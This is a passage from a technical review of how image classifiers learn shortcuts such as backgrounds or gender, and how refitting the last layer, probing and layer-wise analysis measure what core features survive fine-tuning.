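1. Fine-tune the whole network on the skewed training set in the ordinary way. Then freeze the backbone and discard the head.
2. Take held-out images and balance the groups. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background and over 460 landbirds on each, so a balanced draw contains 133 images per group, or 532 in all.
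3. Compute the feature vectors of these images and rescale each of the 2,048 features to have mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. To choose the penalty strength, fit on half of the validation images and measure worst-group accuracy on the other half.
5. Repeat the fit on ten balanced draws and average the weights.

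The penalty matters because there are nearly four times as many features as images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested DFR on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious feature because only about 1% of the training images show blond men. The table compares DFR with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group. Group DRO needs group labels for all the training images, while DFR needs them only for the validation images.

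| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

DFR lowers the average accuracy because the new head no longer relies on the background or gender, which is a helpful clue in most of the training images. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so those images count for most of it.

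### Is the shortcut in the head?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the backbone represents the bird well and that the errors come mainly from the weights of the head. They support this with results from eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and image augmentation on Waterbirds. The models' own worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but with refitted heads it ranged only from 88.0% to 93.1%. The model at 24.1% reached 88.0% after refitting, so its own predictions were very weak evidence of what its backbone still encoded.

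They also trained backbones without any images from the minority groups, then fitted the new head using those images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%. On CelebA, where they had removed the blond men, it rose from 21.7% to 89.0%. When the backbone had trained on the blond men too, a head fitted to a balanced subset of the training images reached only 80.7%. They attribute this to the backbone fitting its own training images closely, which makes the features of those images differ from the features of new images in the same group. A probe therefore needs balanced images that were not used to train the backbone.

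Retraining more of the network on the balanced images did not help. On Waterbirds, retraining either the last layer or the last two layers gave 93.1%, while retraining the whole last block gave 90.7%. This is weak evidence about the backbone, because the drop could also come from overfitting more weights to so few images.

These experiments show that a new head is enough to remove most of the shortcut's effect, but fine-tuning may still have biased the backbone. It could have increased the background differences in the feature vectors, and the rescaling and refitting would then have compensated. The background also remains readable, so a later head could learn the shortcut again.

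### Inherited from ImageNet or learned in fine-tuning

The ResNet-50 had already trained on many photographs of birds in ImageNet, so the bird feature that DFR finds could have come entirely from there. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the same kind of balanced head to the untouched ImageNet backbone. They also trained a backbone on each dataset from random weights. The table gives worst-group accuracies with the refitted heads:

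| Backbone | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, no fine-tuning | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Random start, trained on the dataset | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet weights, then fine-tuned | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, most of the bird feature was readable before fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning on the skewed images added about 4 points. The dataset is too small for a model to learn the feature from it alone, since the randomly initialized backbone ended close to the 50% expected from guessing.

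The results on CelebA were the opposite. The ImageNet backbone was much worse at hair colour, fine-tuning added 15 points, and a backbone with no pretraining came within about 3 points of the best result. These results give good support to Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that networks learn core features despite a shortcut. Their Waterbirds results mainly show that a network can keep a core feature it already had while its predictions follow the background.

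The most striking Waterbirds results are therefore not evidence that fine-tuning taught the network much about birds. The backbone that trained without minority groups reached 89.9%, and the backbone of the model that scored 24.1% reached 88.0%. Both are close to the 88.7% of a backbone that had never trained on Waterbirds. But on CelebA, a backbone that trained without any blond men reached 89.0%, up from 73.1% before training, so it must have learned about hair colour from the other groups.

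Izmailov and colleagues ran the same check on many more models. Their ResNet-50 scored 88.2% before fine-tuning and 92.9% after. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k dataset, went from 94% to 94.3%. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-22k, so there was little left to learn. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features. It is still useful for testing whether features survive, since the core feature is readable before fine-tuning.

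### Comparing training methods by their refitted heads

Many researchers had tried to stop models from relying on shortcuts by changing how the whole network trains. Izmailov and colleagues asked whether such methods produce better features or only a better head. They trained a ResNet-50 with each method, recorded the network's worst-group accuracy, then applied DFR. Early stopping here means keeping the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images.

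| Training method | Waterbirds: own head | Waterbirds: refitted | CelebA: own head | CelebA: refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Equal weight for each class | 65.4% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 88.3% |
| Equal weight for each group | 67.7% | 91.3% | 49.1% | 85.4% |
| The same, with early stopping | 77.4% | 90.7% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
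| Group DRO, with early stopping | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

The methods differ by up to 25 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA when each uses its own head, but only by about 3 and 6 points after refitting. With refitted heads, no method beats ordinary fine-tuning by more than 2 points. Refitting barely improves group DRO with early stopping, so its head must already weight the features well.

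The Waterbirds columns are weaker evidence than the CelebA results. An ImageNet backbone without fine-tuning already scores 88.2% on Waterbirds with a balanced head, so any reasonable training method would have produced a similar refitted score. The networks had to learn much more during training on CelebA, and the refitted scores are close there too.

Early stopping has a large effect on the models' own heads but little effect on the features. With ordinary fine-tuning, five epochs were enough to reach nearly the best refitted score on every dataset, and further training changed that score little. Over the same period, worst-group accuracy with the model's own head fell on some datasets. Longer training can therefore increase reliance on a spurious feature without making the core feature less readable.

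### Architecture and pretraining data

The choice of pretrained model affects how readable the bird features are more than the training method does. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds, including convolutional networks and vision transformers with various kinds of pretraining. With their own heads, many had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% despite different average accuracies. With refitted heads, worst-group accuracy rose roughly linearly with average accuracy, so the models that were best on ordinary test images also had the most readable bird features. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% with its own head and 97.2% with a refitted one. They found no clear difference between convolutional networks and transformers of similar accuracy.

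Among ResNet-50 models, those pretrained on labelled ImageNet images had the best refitted scores. Three methods that learn from unlabelled images came close, while randomly initialized models did badly on both Waterbirds and satellite images. On the satellite images, unlike on Waterbirds, training on the target data made the core feature more readable in every model tested.

Izmailov and colleagues also fitted probes for the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how well these probes could read the background. For a ResNet-50, the background probe's worst-group accuracy was about 91%, so the background and the bird were about equally readable. On CelebA, gender became less readable in many models during training, even though the models' own heads relied on it heavily. A model can therefore come to rely more on a shortcut without the spurious feature becoming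 more readable.

### Balanced and biased probe data

All the refitted scores above depend on balanced data, since a probe fitted to skewed data can also learn the shortcut. A small model shows how much this lowers the score.

Suppose the frozen features give a noisy reading of the bird, $z_1 = y + n_1$, and one of the background, $z_2 = c + n_2$. The label $y$ is $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, and $c$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, with both values equally common. The noise terms are independent, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $y$ and $c$ in the probe's training data. The best least-squares probe weights the two readings in the ratio

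$$w_1 : w_2 = (1 - \rho^2 + \sigma_2^2) : \rho\,\sigma_1^2 .$$

With balanced data, $\rho = 0$ and the background gets no weight. With perfect correlation, the ratio is $\sigma_2^2 : \sigma_1^2$, so the less noisy reading gets more weight, whether or not it's the core feature. For illustration, let both readings have the same amount of noise, so that either one alone would be right 93% of the time:

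| Agreement of bird and background in the probe's training data | Weight on background relative to bird | Accuracy when they match | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 0.64 | 98% | 67% |
| 100% | 1 | 98% | 50% |

The features are identical in all three rows. The middle row resembles the real fine-tuned models, which had high average accuracy but a worst-group accuracy of about 70%, even though the bird features remained readable.

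Kirichenko and colleagues compared several ways of refitting the last layer of a ResNet-50. "Resampling" means showing images from the small groups more often, and "subsampling" means discarding images from the large ones.

| Data for the new head | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, classes resampled | 74.5% | 52.9% |
| Training images, groups resampled | 76.5% | 56.1% |
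| Validation images, groups resampled | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Training images, groups subsampled | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Validation images, groups subsampled | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The choice of data and balancing method changes the measured score by 18 points on Waterbirds and 35 on CelebA. The last two rows also use the penalty and averaging from DFR, so balancing doesn't explain the whole difference. But resampling has an obvious weakness because it repeats the same 56 waterbirds on land, and a head with 2,048 weights per class can memorise them while still using the background for everything else.

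The Waterbirds validation set can hide this problem because the background doesn't predict the label, even before any balancing. Half the images of each type of bird have land backgrounds and half have water. The CelebA validation set has the same skew as its training set, which may be why resampling works so much less well there.

Some researchers had nevertheless reported gains from refitting the head on held-out images with the same skew as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that this worked because a network squeezes its training images into tight clusters dominated by the majority groups, so refitting on held-out images would produce a fairer head. Their experiments did not support this. Refitting gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out images had exactly the same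 group balance as the training set.

Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to methods that balance the groups indirectly. Giving both classes equal weight on Waterbirds, for example, raises the share of waterbirds on land from about 1.2% to 2.5%. Another method gives more weight to images that the original model gets wrong, many of which come from the minority groups. They also note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, which is another reason not to read much into differences of a point or two between high scores.

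Finding suitable probe data doesn't always require group labels. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, selected training images that the fine-tuned model classified with low confidence. They filtered out likely labelling errors, clustered the remaining images by their features, and looked at a few from each cluster to find those where the shortcut fails. Refitting the head on this selection raised worst-group accuracy from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA.

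The data used to train a probe also affect how much it relies on backgrounds in natural photographs, though the effect is smaller. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted two heads to the same ImageNet backbone, one on ordinary photographs in nine broad categories and one on photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds. On test images with random backgrounds, the first head predicted the background's category instead of the object's 14.8% of the time. The second did so 11.2% of the time, so training on swapped backgrounds reduced the background's influence but did not eliminate it.

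### CLIP and SigLIP 2

The background problem also exists in newer backbones, even before fine-tuning. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, a more recent model that also learns from images and captions, as zero-shot classifiers on Waterbirds. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 51.3%, compared with an average of 74.5%, and SigLIP 2's was 50.9%, compared with 72.4%. Neither model had trained on the skewed images, so the errors came from pretraining or from a poor match between the features and the class names.

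To find out how these models combine objects and backgrounds, Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto unrelated scenes 300,000 times and compared each combined image's feature vector with the sum of the vectors for the object and the scene. With a ViT-B/16 backbone, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 to 0.75 for models trained on ImageNet labels, and 0.66 for DINOv2. This resembles the additive scores that Kirichenko and colleagues found in ResNet-50, and it would explain why a linear head can separate the object from its background. But the effect may be weaker than it appears, because image vectors in these models all point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated ones can have a fairly high cosine similarity.

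Zaazou and Thomas use this additivity to make the background harder to read. For each cut-out object, they average the original model's feature vectors over many random backgrounds, then train the backbone to produce that average on any background. A head fitted to this backbone reached a worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds, even though bird and background agreed in every image in its training data. The two-reading model predicts this result, because at $\rho = 1$ the head gives less weight to a noisier background reading. A biased probe therefore reproduces the shortcut only to the extent that the spurious feature is easy to read from the backbone.

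The test was favourable because this extra training used objects and scenes from the same two image collections as Waterbirds. But a control model trained on the same composite images with ordinary class labels did worse on the 95% version of the dataset, so exposure to varied backgrounds can't explain all of the improvement.

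## Shortcuts of known strength: when the core feature is lost

On Waterbirds, a linear probe could decode the type of bird from the ImageNet backbone before fine-tuning, so those experiments mostly tested whether a pretrained feature would survive. Researchers have also generated datasets to find out when a core feature stops being decodable. In these datasets, they control how often the shortcut agrees with the label and how hard the core feature is to compute. In many of these experiments the network starts from random weights, so a feature may be missing because training never produced it rather than because fine-tuning destroyed it.

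### Shape, colour and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. From these they could select training sets in which two features were perfectly correlated, partly correlated or uncorrelated. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to classify images by one feature. Then they froze the network and fitted a linear probe for each feature, using images in which the features were uncorrelated.

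Linear probes classified colour with 100% accuracy from the untrained ResNet-50 and from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet. Accuracy was lower for shape and lowest for texture, but both were well above the chance level of 14.3%. Training a network to classify one feature raised probe accuracy for that feature, unless it was already 100%. It lowered accuracy for the other two features, though both stayed above chance.

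In the next experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly, so a network could use either or both. When these were shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly readable after training and shape was much less so. In ResNet-50 and in two of the three probed AlexNet layers, shape was even less readable than before training. When the features were shape and texture, shape was easier to read than texture after training, and texture fell below its untrained level in one AlexNet layer. Both times, the favoured feature was the one that probes could read more easily from the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest probing an untrained network to predict which features a model will use, since this takes little compute. The pattern held in both architectures, but the evidence covers only two pairs of features.

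If shape is the core feature and colour the shortcut, perfect agreement between them suppresses the core feature in this case. Imperfect agreement had a much weaker effect. Hermann and Lampinen let one feature determine the label and made a second one match it in 10% to 90% of the images, where 10% is chance. The first feature always became more readable than in the untrained network. The second usually became less readable, by about the same amount at most levels of agreement. It became slightly more readable only at 90%.

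A network can rely more on a shortcut than on a more reliable core feature if the core feature is hard enough to compute. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with lists of 32 binary numbers instead of images. A single linear layer could compute the easy feature, while the hard one depended on whether two of the inputs differed. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the easy one agreed 80% of the time, a small network trained from scratch relied more on the easy feature. The best rule would always follow the hard feature and be right 90% of the time, because the odds favour the hard feature by 9 to 4 when the two disagree.

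In this experiment, probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it. Probes with a hidden layer, fitted to more examples, did only slightly better. A probe could still recover the value of a single input about 80% of the time, so the network had passed on the inputs that make up the hard feature without combining them. Probes could not read the hard feature before training either, which means the network failed to learn it rather than losing it. The network had little chance to learn it from only 256 training examples.

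### Features that are readable but weak

A network that has learned two features equally well may still represent one of them much more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks from scratch with a separate output for each of two properties, so that neither could replace the other. The easy property was the value of one binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new data.

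To measure how strongly a network represents a property $f(x)$, Lampinen and colleagues predict the feature vector from the property, which reverses the direction of a probe. With the mean feature vector subtracted, the share of variance that the property explains is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - W f(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The easy property explained far more of the variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard property.

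The network still used the hard property despite its small share. By shifting the feature vectors along either property's direction, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers for that property without changing its answers for the other. Reversing the answers for the hard property took a smaller shift.

The difference in strength affects which property a new classifier relies on. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen features to predict a label that both properties predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, even though the backbone represented the hard one well enough for perfect accuracy.

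Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap, but the gap disappeared only when Lampinen and colleagues also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the property's four inputs, instead of only by whether their sum was odd. A network can compute a complicated property in many ways, so some of its variance may belong to intermediate steps. A property present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%.

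Their results on images were less regular. Colour explained the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, but shape explained the most in ResNets, which have them. Yet both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When the images contained three objects and the labels were binary, colour and texture were stronger than shape in both kinds. So an easily learned feature is not always the strongest in a ResNet, the type of backbone used in most of the Waterbirds experiments.

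### Dominoes

Trivedi and colleagues had found that a fully fine-tuned model followed a handwritten digit instead of the picture joined to it, but they had not probed the backbone for the picture. Kirichenko and colleagues ran this kind of probe on the *Dominoes* datasets, which stack one small image on top of another. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and it serves as the shortcut. The bottom half defines the label and comes in three versions:

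- MNIST-MNIST has a handwritten 7 or 9.
- MNIST-Fashion has a coat or a dress, from a collection of small grey clothing pictures.
- MNIST-CIFAR has a car or a truck from CIFAR-10.

They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on images in which the two halves agreed 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. They then fitted a new head to held-out images with equal numbers of every combination.

At 100% agreement, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. Yet on MNIST-MNIST, a new head distinguished 7s from 9s with a worst-group accuracy of 99%. The 0% score is therefore evidence only that the old head followed the top digit whenever the halves disagreed. The halves always agreed in training, so following the top digit was never penalised.

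Kirichenko and colleagues point out that testing the network with the top half blacked out can give misleading results. An empty space looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels, so the network may still be classifying the top half. Refitting the head avoids this problem because the test images are complete.

The 99% does not all come from training on the bottom half, however. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, so filters that detect pen strokes in the top half also detect them in the bottom half. To measure this effect, Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on the top digits alone, then fitted a new head to its features for the complete images. This gives the following comparison at 100% agreement:

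| Dataset | Worst group, own head | New head on features from the top digits alone | New head on the network trained on both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MNIST | 0% | 92.5% | 99% |
| MNIST-Fashion | 0% | 92.1% | about the same as from the top digits alone |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0% | 61.4% | about the same as from the top digits alone |

MNIST-MNIST is the only dataset with clear evidence that the network learned something about the core feature. A linear probe could tell coats from dresses, but it did about as well on a network that had never been trained on images of clothes. For cars and trucks, the probe barely beat the 50% expected from guessing. MNIST-CIFAR at 100% agreement is therefore a clear failure to learn the core feature. The network had no pretrained features for cars and trucks, the top digit was much easier to learn, and the digit alone was enough to classify every training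 image.

A few exceptions in the training data were enough to change this. At 95% and 99% agreement, the new head was nearly as accurate as a network trained with the top half blacked out, and more accurate on all three datasets than a head trained on features from top digits alone. If Kirichenko and colleagues used all the cars and trucks in the CIFAR-10 training set and held out a fifth of them, there would be about 80 exceptions at 99% agreement.

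They also coloured MNIST digits, which gives more levels of agreement. There are five classes, each containing two digits, and each class has its own usual colour. These are the worst-group accuracies of a small convolutional network:

| Agreement of digit class and colour | Own head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | not reported |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
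| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

As agreement rose from 80% to 95%, the network's own accuracy fell by 44 points, while the core feature became only about 2 points less readable. Readability fell more between 95% and 99.5%. We can't tell how much of the final 77.3% the network learned from the digits, because Kirichenko and colleagues report no corresponding score for an untrained network or one trained on colour alone.

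These results seem to conflict with those of Hermann and Lampinen because the two teams compare their probe scores with different baselines. Hermann and Lampinen use an untrained network, and a feature can score below that baseline while remaining readable. Kirichenko and colleagues use a network trained without the shortcut. Both teams found the worst results when the shortcut agreed perfectly with the core feature and the core feature was harder to learn.

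### When the core feature is the noisier one

In Dominoes, the bottom half always matches the label. Real labels contain mistakes, and some objects are hard to classify even for experts, so a shortcut can predict the training labels more reliably than the core feature does. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out what this does to the features. In their model, the core inputs $x_1$ determine the label up to some noise, and the spurious inputs $x_2$ are a noisy copy of the label during training but only noise at test time:

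$$y = x_1\beta + \epsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} y\gamma^\top + \epsilon_{\text{spu}} & \text{in training,}\\ \epsilon_{\text{spu}} & \text{at test time.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed unit vectors. The core noise has variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, and $\epsilon_{\text{spu}}$ has variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ in each direction. The network is a two-layer linear model like that of Kumar and colleagues, but it is trained from random weights on unlimited data. After training, its head is refit on data from the test distribution.

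The lowest possible training loss requires both kinds of input. The share of the weight on the core feature is

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

Training favors learning the core feature even when a strong shortcut is available, because averaging two noisy readings reduces the error. If the core reading is much noisier than the spurious one, though, it will get little weight in the average.

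A version with a single learned feature shows why a new head may be unable to repair this. That feature is a mixture of the two readings, and a new head can only rescale it. Enlarging the core part to its proper size also enlarges the spurious part, which is now pure noise. With invented variances, and a core signal $x_1\beta$ of variance 1, the mixture gives these results:

| Noise in core reading | Noise in spurious reading | Weight on core feature, $\alpha$ | Share of core signal a new head recovers |
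|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11% |

Ye and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with several features. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, then after long training the error with a refitted head is at most $1 + \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the lowest possible error. If the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound instead, and the error with a refitted head can be far above the lowest possible error when the spurious noise is very small.

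They tested the condition on Dominoes images with a network pretrained on ImageNet, adding different amounts of noise to the two features. They refitted the head before and after training the whole network. Training raised the refitted accuracy when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one and lowered it when the core feature was noisier. Among the experiments with shortcuts of known strength, this one gives the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can make a core feature less readable than it was after pretraining.

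The same condition may explain why Waterbirds gave such good results. Ye and colleagues put its core noise at 0% and its spurious noise at 5%, which is the favourable case. Hill and colleagues found some wrong labels in the dataset, so the core noise is above zero, but it is probably still lower than the spurious noise.

Noise levels alone aren't enough to predict which feature a network will learn. In Hermann and Lampinen's binary task, the hard feature disagreed with the label 10% of the time and the easy one 20%, yet the network relied on the easy one. Ye and colleagues' linear model has no features that are hard to compute, so it leaves out this effect. On Dominoes at 100% agreement, both noise levels are zero, so the formula for $\alpha$ is undefined. The outcome must then depend on how easy the features are to learn and which of them the network had at the start.

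Ye and colleagues' remedy is to extract some features without using the labels, for example by principal component analysis, and freeze them. Ordinary training then learns the remaining features, and a new head can use both sets. Since the frozen features don't depend on the labels, a reliable shortcut can't displace them. They report an improvement of 4.5 points over other training methods when the feature noise was large.

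### Splitting the added error

A refitted head shows how much of the damage lies outside the head, but a deep network has many other layers that could be responsible. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured the contribution of each part. They began with three clean datasets in which the potential shortcut was unrelated to the label, then made a skewed version of each:

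- On CIFAR-10, they blended a small MNIST digit into the upper left corner. In the skewed version, the digit matches the class of the picture.
- On Waterbirds, they replaced backgrounds so that waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land.
- On CelebA, they replaced blond men with blond women, and women with other hair colours with men.

Tsoy and Konstantinov applied the change to either 15 of every 16 images or 127 of every 128. Some random backgrounds match the bird by chance, so the background matches the bird in about 97% of images in one version of Waterbirds and 99.6% in the other. Both rates are higher than in the original dataset. All tests used clean images. They compared four architectures, and for most of them they both fine-tuned from ImageNet weights and trained from scratch.

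They divided each network into six blocks. Block 0 is the first convolutional layer and block 5 is the head. To find out what would have happened if only some blocks had learned from clean images, they trained two networks in parallel. When only the head learns from clean images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start two copies of the network from the same weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and make the skewed version of the same batch.
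3. Update the first copy on the skewed batch and the second on the clean batch.
4. Overwrite the second copy's backbone with the first copy's, so that only its head keeps what it learned from clean images.
5. Repeat to the end of training and test both copies on clean images.

Reversing the roles of the two batches gives a clean backbone with a skewed head. The head adapts to the features as they develop, unlike a linear probe fitted to a finished backbone. Tsoy and Konstantinov chose this method because deep networks are sensitive to small changes in training, and it makes the skew in the data the only difference between the copies.

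Let $E(a, b)$ be the error on clean test images of a network whose backbone trained on data $a$ and whose head trained on data $b$, with $c$ for clean and $s$ for skewed. The error added by the skew is $E(s,s) - E(c,c)$, and it can be split in two ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
E(s,s) - E(c,c) &= \underbrace{E(s,s) - E(c,s)}_{\text{encoding}} + \underbrace{E(c,s) - E(c,c)}_{\text{underuse}}\\
&= \underbrace{E(s,s) - E(s,c)}_{\text{amplification}} + \underbrace{E(s,c) - E(c,c)}_{\text{forgetting}} .
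\end{aligned}$$

*Encoding* is the extra error of a skewed head when its backbone also trained on skewed images, and so offers it stronger spurious features. *Forgetting* is the error that remains when a clean head sits on a skewed backbone. These invented error rates show how the calculation works:

| | Head trained on clean images | Head trained on skewed images |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone trained on clean images | 4% | 6% |
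| Backbone trained on skewed images | 9% | 24% |

The skew adds 20 points of error. Encoding accounts for $24 - 6 = 18$ points, or 90% of the total, and forgetting accounts for $9 - 4 = 5$ points, or 25%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they come from two different ways of dividing the total. In this example, almost all of the added error depends on the backbone, but a clean head can remove three quarters of it.

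### Encoding and forgetting by depth

The same subtraction works for any set of blocks. Tsoy and Konstantinov first varied one block at a time and found no single block that accounted for the whole shortcut. When they trained one block of a vision transformer on watermarked images and the rest on clean ones, the block caused about 1% of the added error at most. They then extended the set from the first block upwards and recorded how much each additional block contributed. For a ResNet-18 fine-tuned from ImageNet with the stronger skew, the contributions were:

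| | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 7% | 12% | 19% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Encoding, CelebA | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Forgetting, CelebA | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

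Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features and deep layers mostly forget core ones. Forgetting comes almost entirely from block 4 and the head, but encoding is mostly shallow only in some cases. In the vision transformer on watermarked CIFAR-10, 80% of the encoding came from blocks 1 and 2. In ResNet-18 on CelebA, most of it came from block 4, just below the head. Recognising a person's gender probably needs deeper layers than recognising a watermark. Dataset and architecture together explained over 80% of the variation in where encoding happened.

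This variation limits what one can do by treating particular layers differently, because the best layers to freeze or train more slowly depend on the dataset and architecture. Tsoy and Konstantinov retrained networks with a higher or lower learning rate in some blocks, or with all but one block frozen after a short initial training. Their measurements helped predict which of these changes would reduce the shortcut, but explained only about a third to a half of the differences in outcome. The measurements did not significantly predict the effect of changing the weight penalty.

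### How much of the core feature survives

The large forgetting shares in the last column might suggest that the core features disappear. But the last column is the head, so it measures the error that a clean head removes. Across all four architectures, this was between 67% and 88% of the added error for fine-tuned networks with the stronger skew. Multiplying the shares by the added error gives the approximate number of points that remained:

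| Network, fine-tuned from ImageNet | CIFAR-10: added error, then with a clean head | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 45.2, then 11.0 | 22.8, then 7.5 | 15.3, then 5.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 21.0, then 5.0 | 16.1, then 5.3 | 13.5, then 2.7 |
| DeiT-Ti (vision transformer) | 14.1, then 2.7 | 17.9, then 5.6 | 14.6, then 2.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 9.7, then 1.9 | 10.1, then 2.0 | 15.0, then 1.8 |

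These results support Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that most of the damage is in the head, but they also show that the backbone is worse than one trained on clean images. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-18 with a skewed backbone and a clean head had an error of about 7.4%, compared with 2.1% when the whole network was trained on clean images. A shortage of data for the head can't explain this difference, because the clean head was trained on a clean version of every training image.

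Calling this remainder "forgetting" is misleading if it suggests that the backbone once had the feature and lost it. Tsoy and Konstantinov compare the skewed backbone with one trained on clean images, not with the ImageNet backbone before fine-tuning. A backbone can improve during skewed fine-tuning and still end up worse than one trained on clean images. This probably happened on Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues found the bird slightly easier to decode after skewed fine-tuning than before.

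ImageNet pretraining reduced the added error that remained with a clean head on two of the three datasets. By the same calculation, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the stronger skew still had about 10.8 points of added error on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.0 for the fine-tuned one. On Waterbirds, the figures were about 10.2 and 5.3. On CelebA, the model trained from scratch had less added error than the fine-tuned one, at 1.6 points compared with 2.7.

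A stronger shortcut shifted a larger share of the added error to the head, but it also did more damage to the backbone. For the vision transformer fine-tuned on watermarked CIFAR-10, a clean head removed 64% of the added error when 15 of every 16 images carried the skew and 81% when 127 of every 128 did. The total added error grew from 5.2 to 14.1 points, so the part the clean head couldn't remove rose from about 1.9 points to 2.7.

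## Biases present before fine-tuning: which ones carry over

On Waterbirds and Dominoes, the shortcut came from the new training images. A shortcut can also come from pretraining, and fine-tuning may or may not remove it. So a model could still be biased even if every misleading correlation were removed from the new dataset.

### A yellow square on dogs

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted a bias that they could control exactly. They added a yellow square to some of the photographs in ImageNet's 118 dog classes and left the labels unchanged. They trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on the modified ImageNet and another on the original. They then adapted each model to new datasets without squares, such as CIFAR-10, both by training a new head on a frozen backbone and by full fine-tuning.

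To measure the remaining bias, they added the square to test images and counted how often a correct answer became wrong:

$$\text{success rate} = \Pr\big[C(T(x)) \neq y \;\big|\; C(x) = y\big].$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $T$ adds the square and $y$ is the correct label. The term "success" comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants such a trigger on purpose. A square can also cause errors by hiding part of an object, so the baseline is the model pretrained on clean images.

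Salman and colleagues also tested three biases that involve ordinary picture content:

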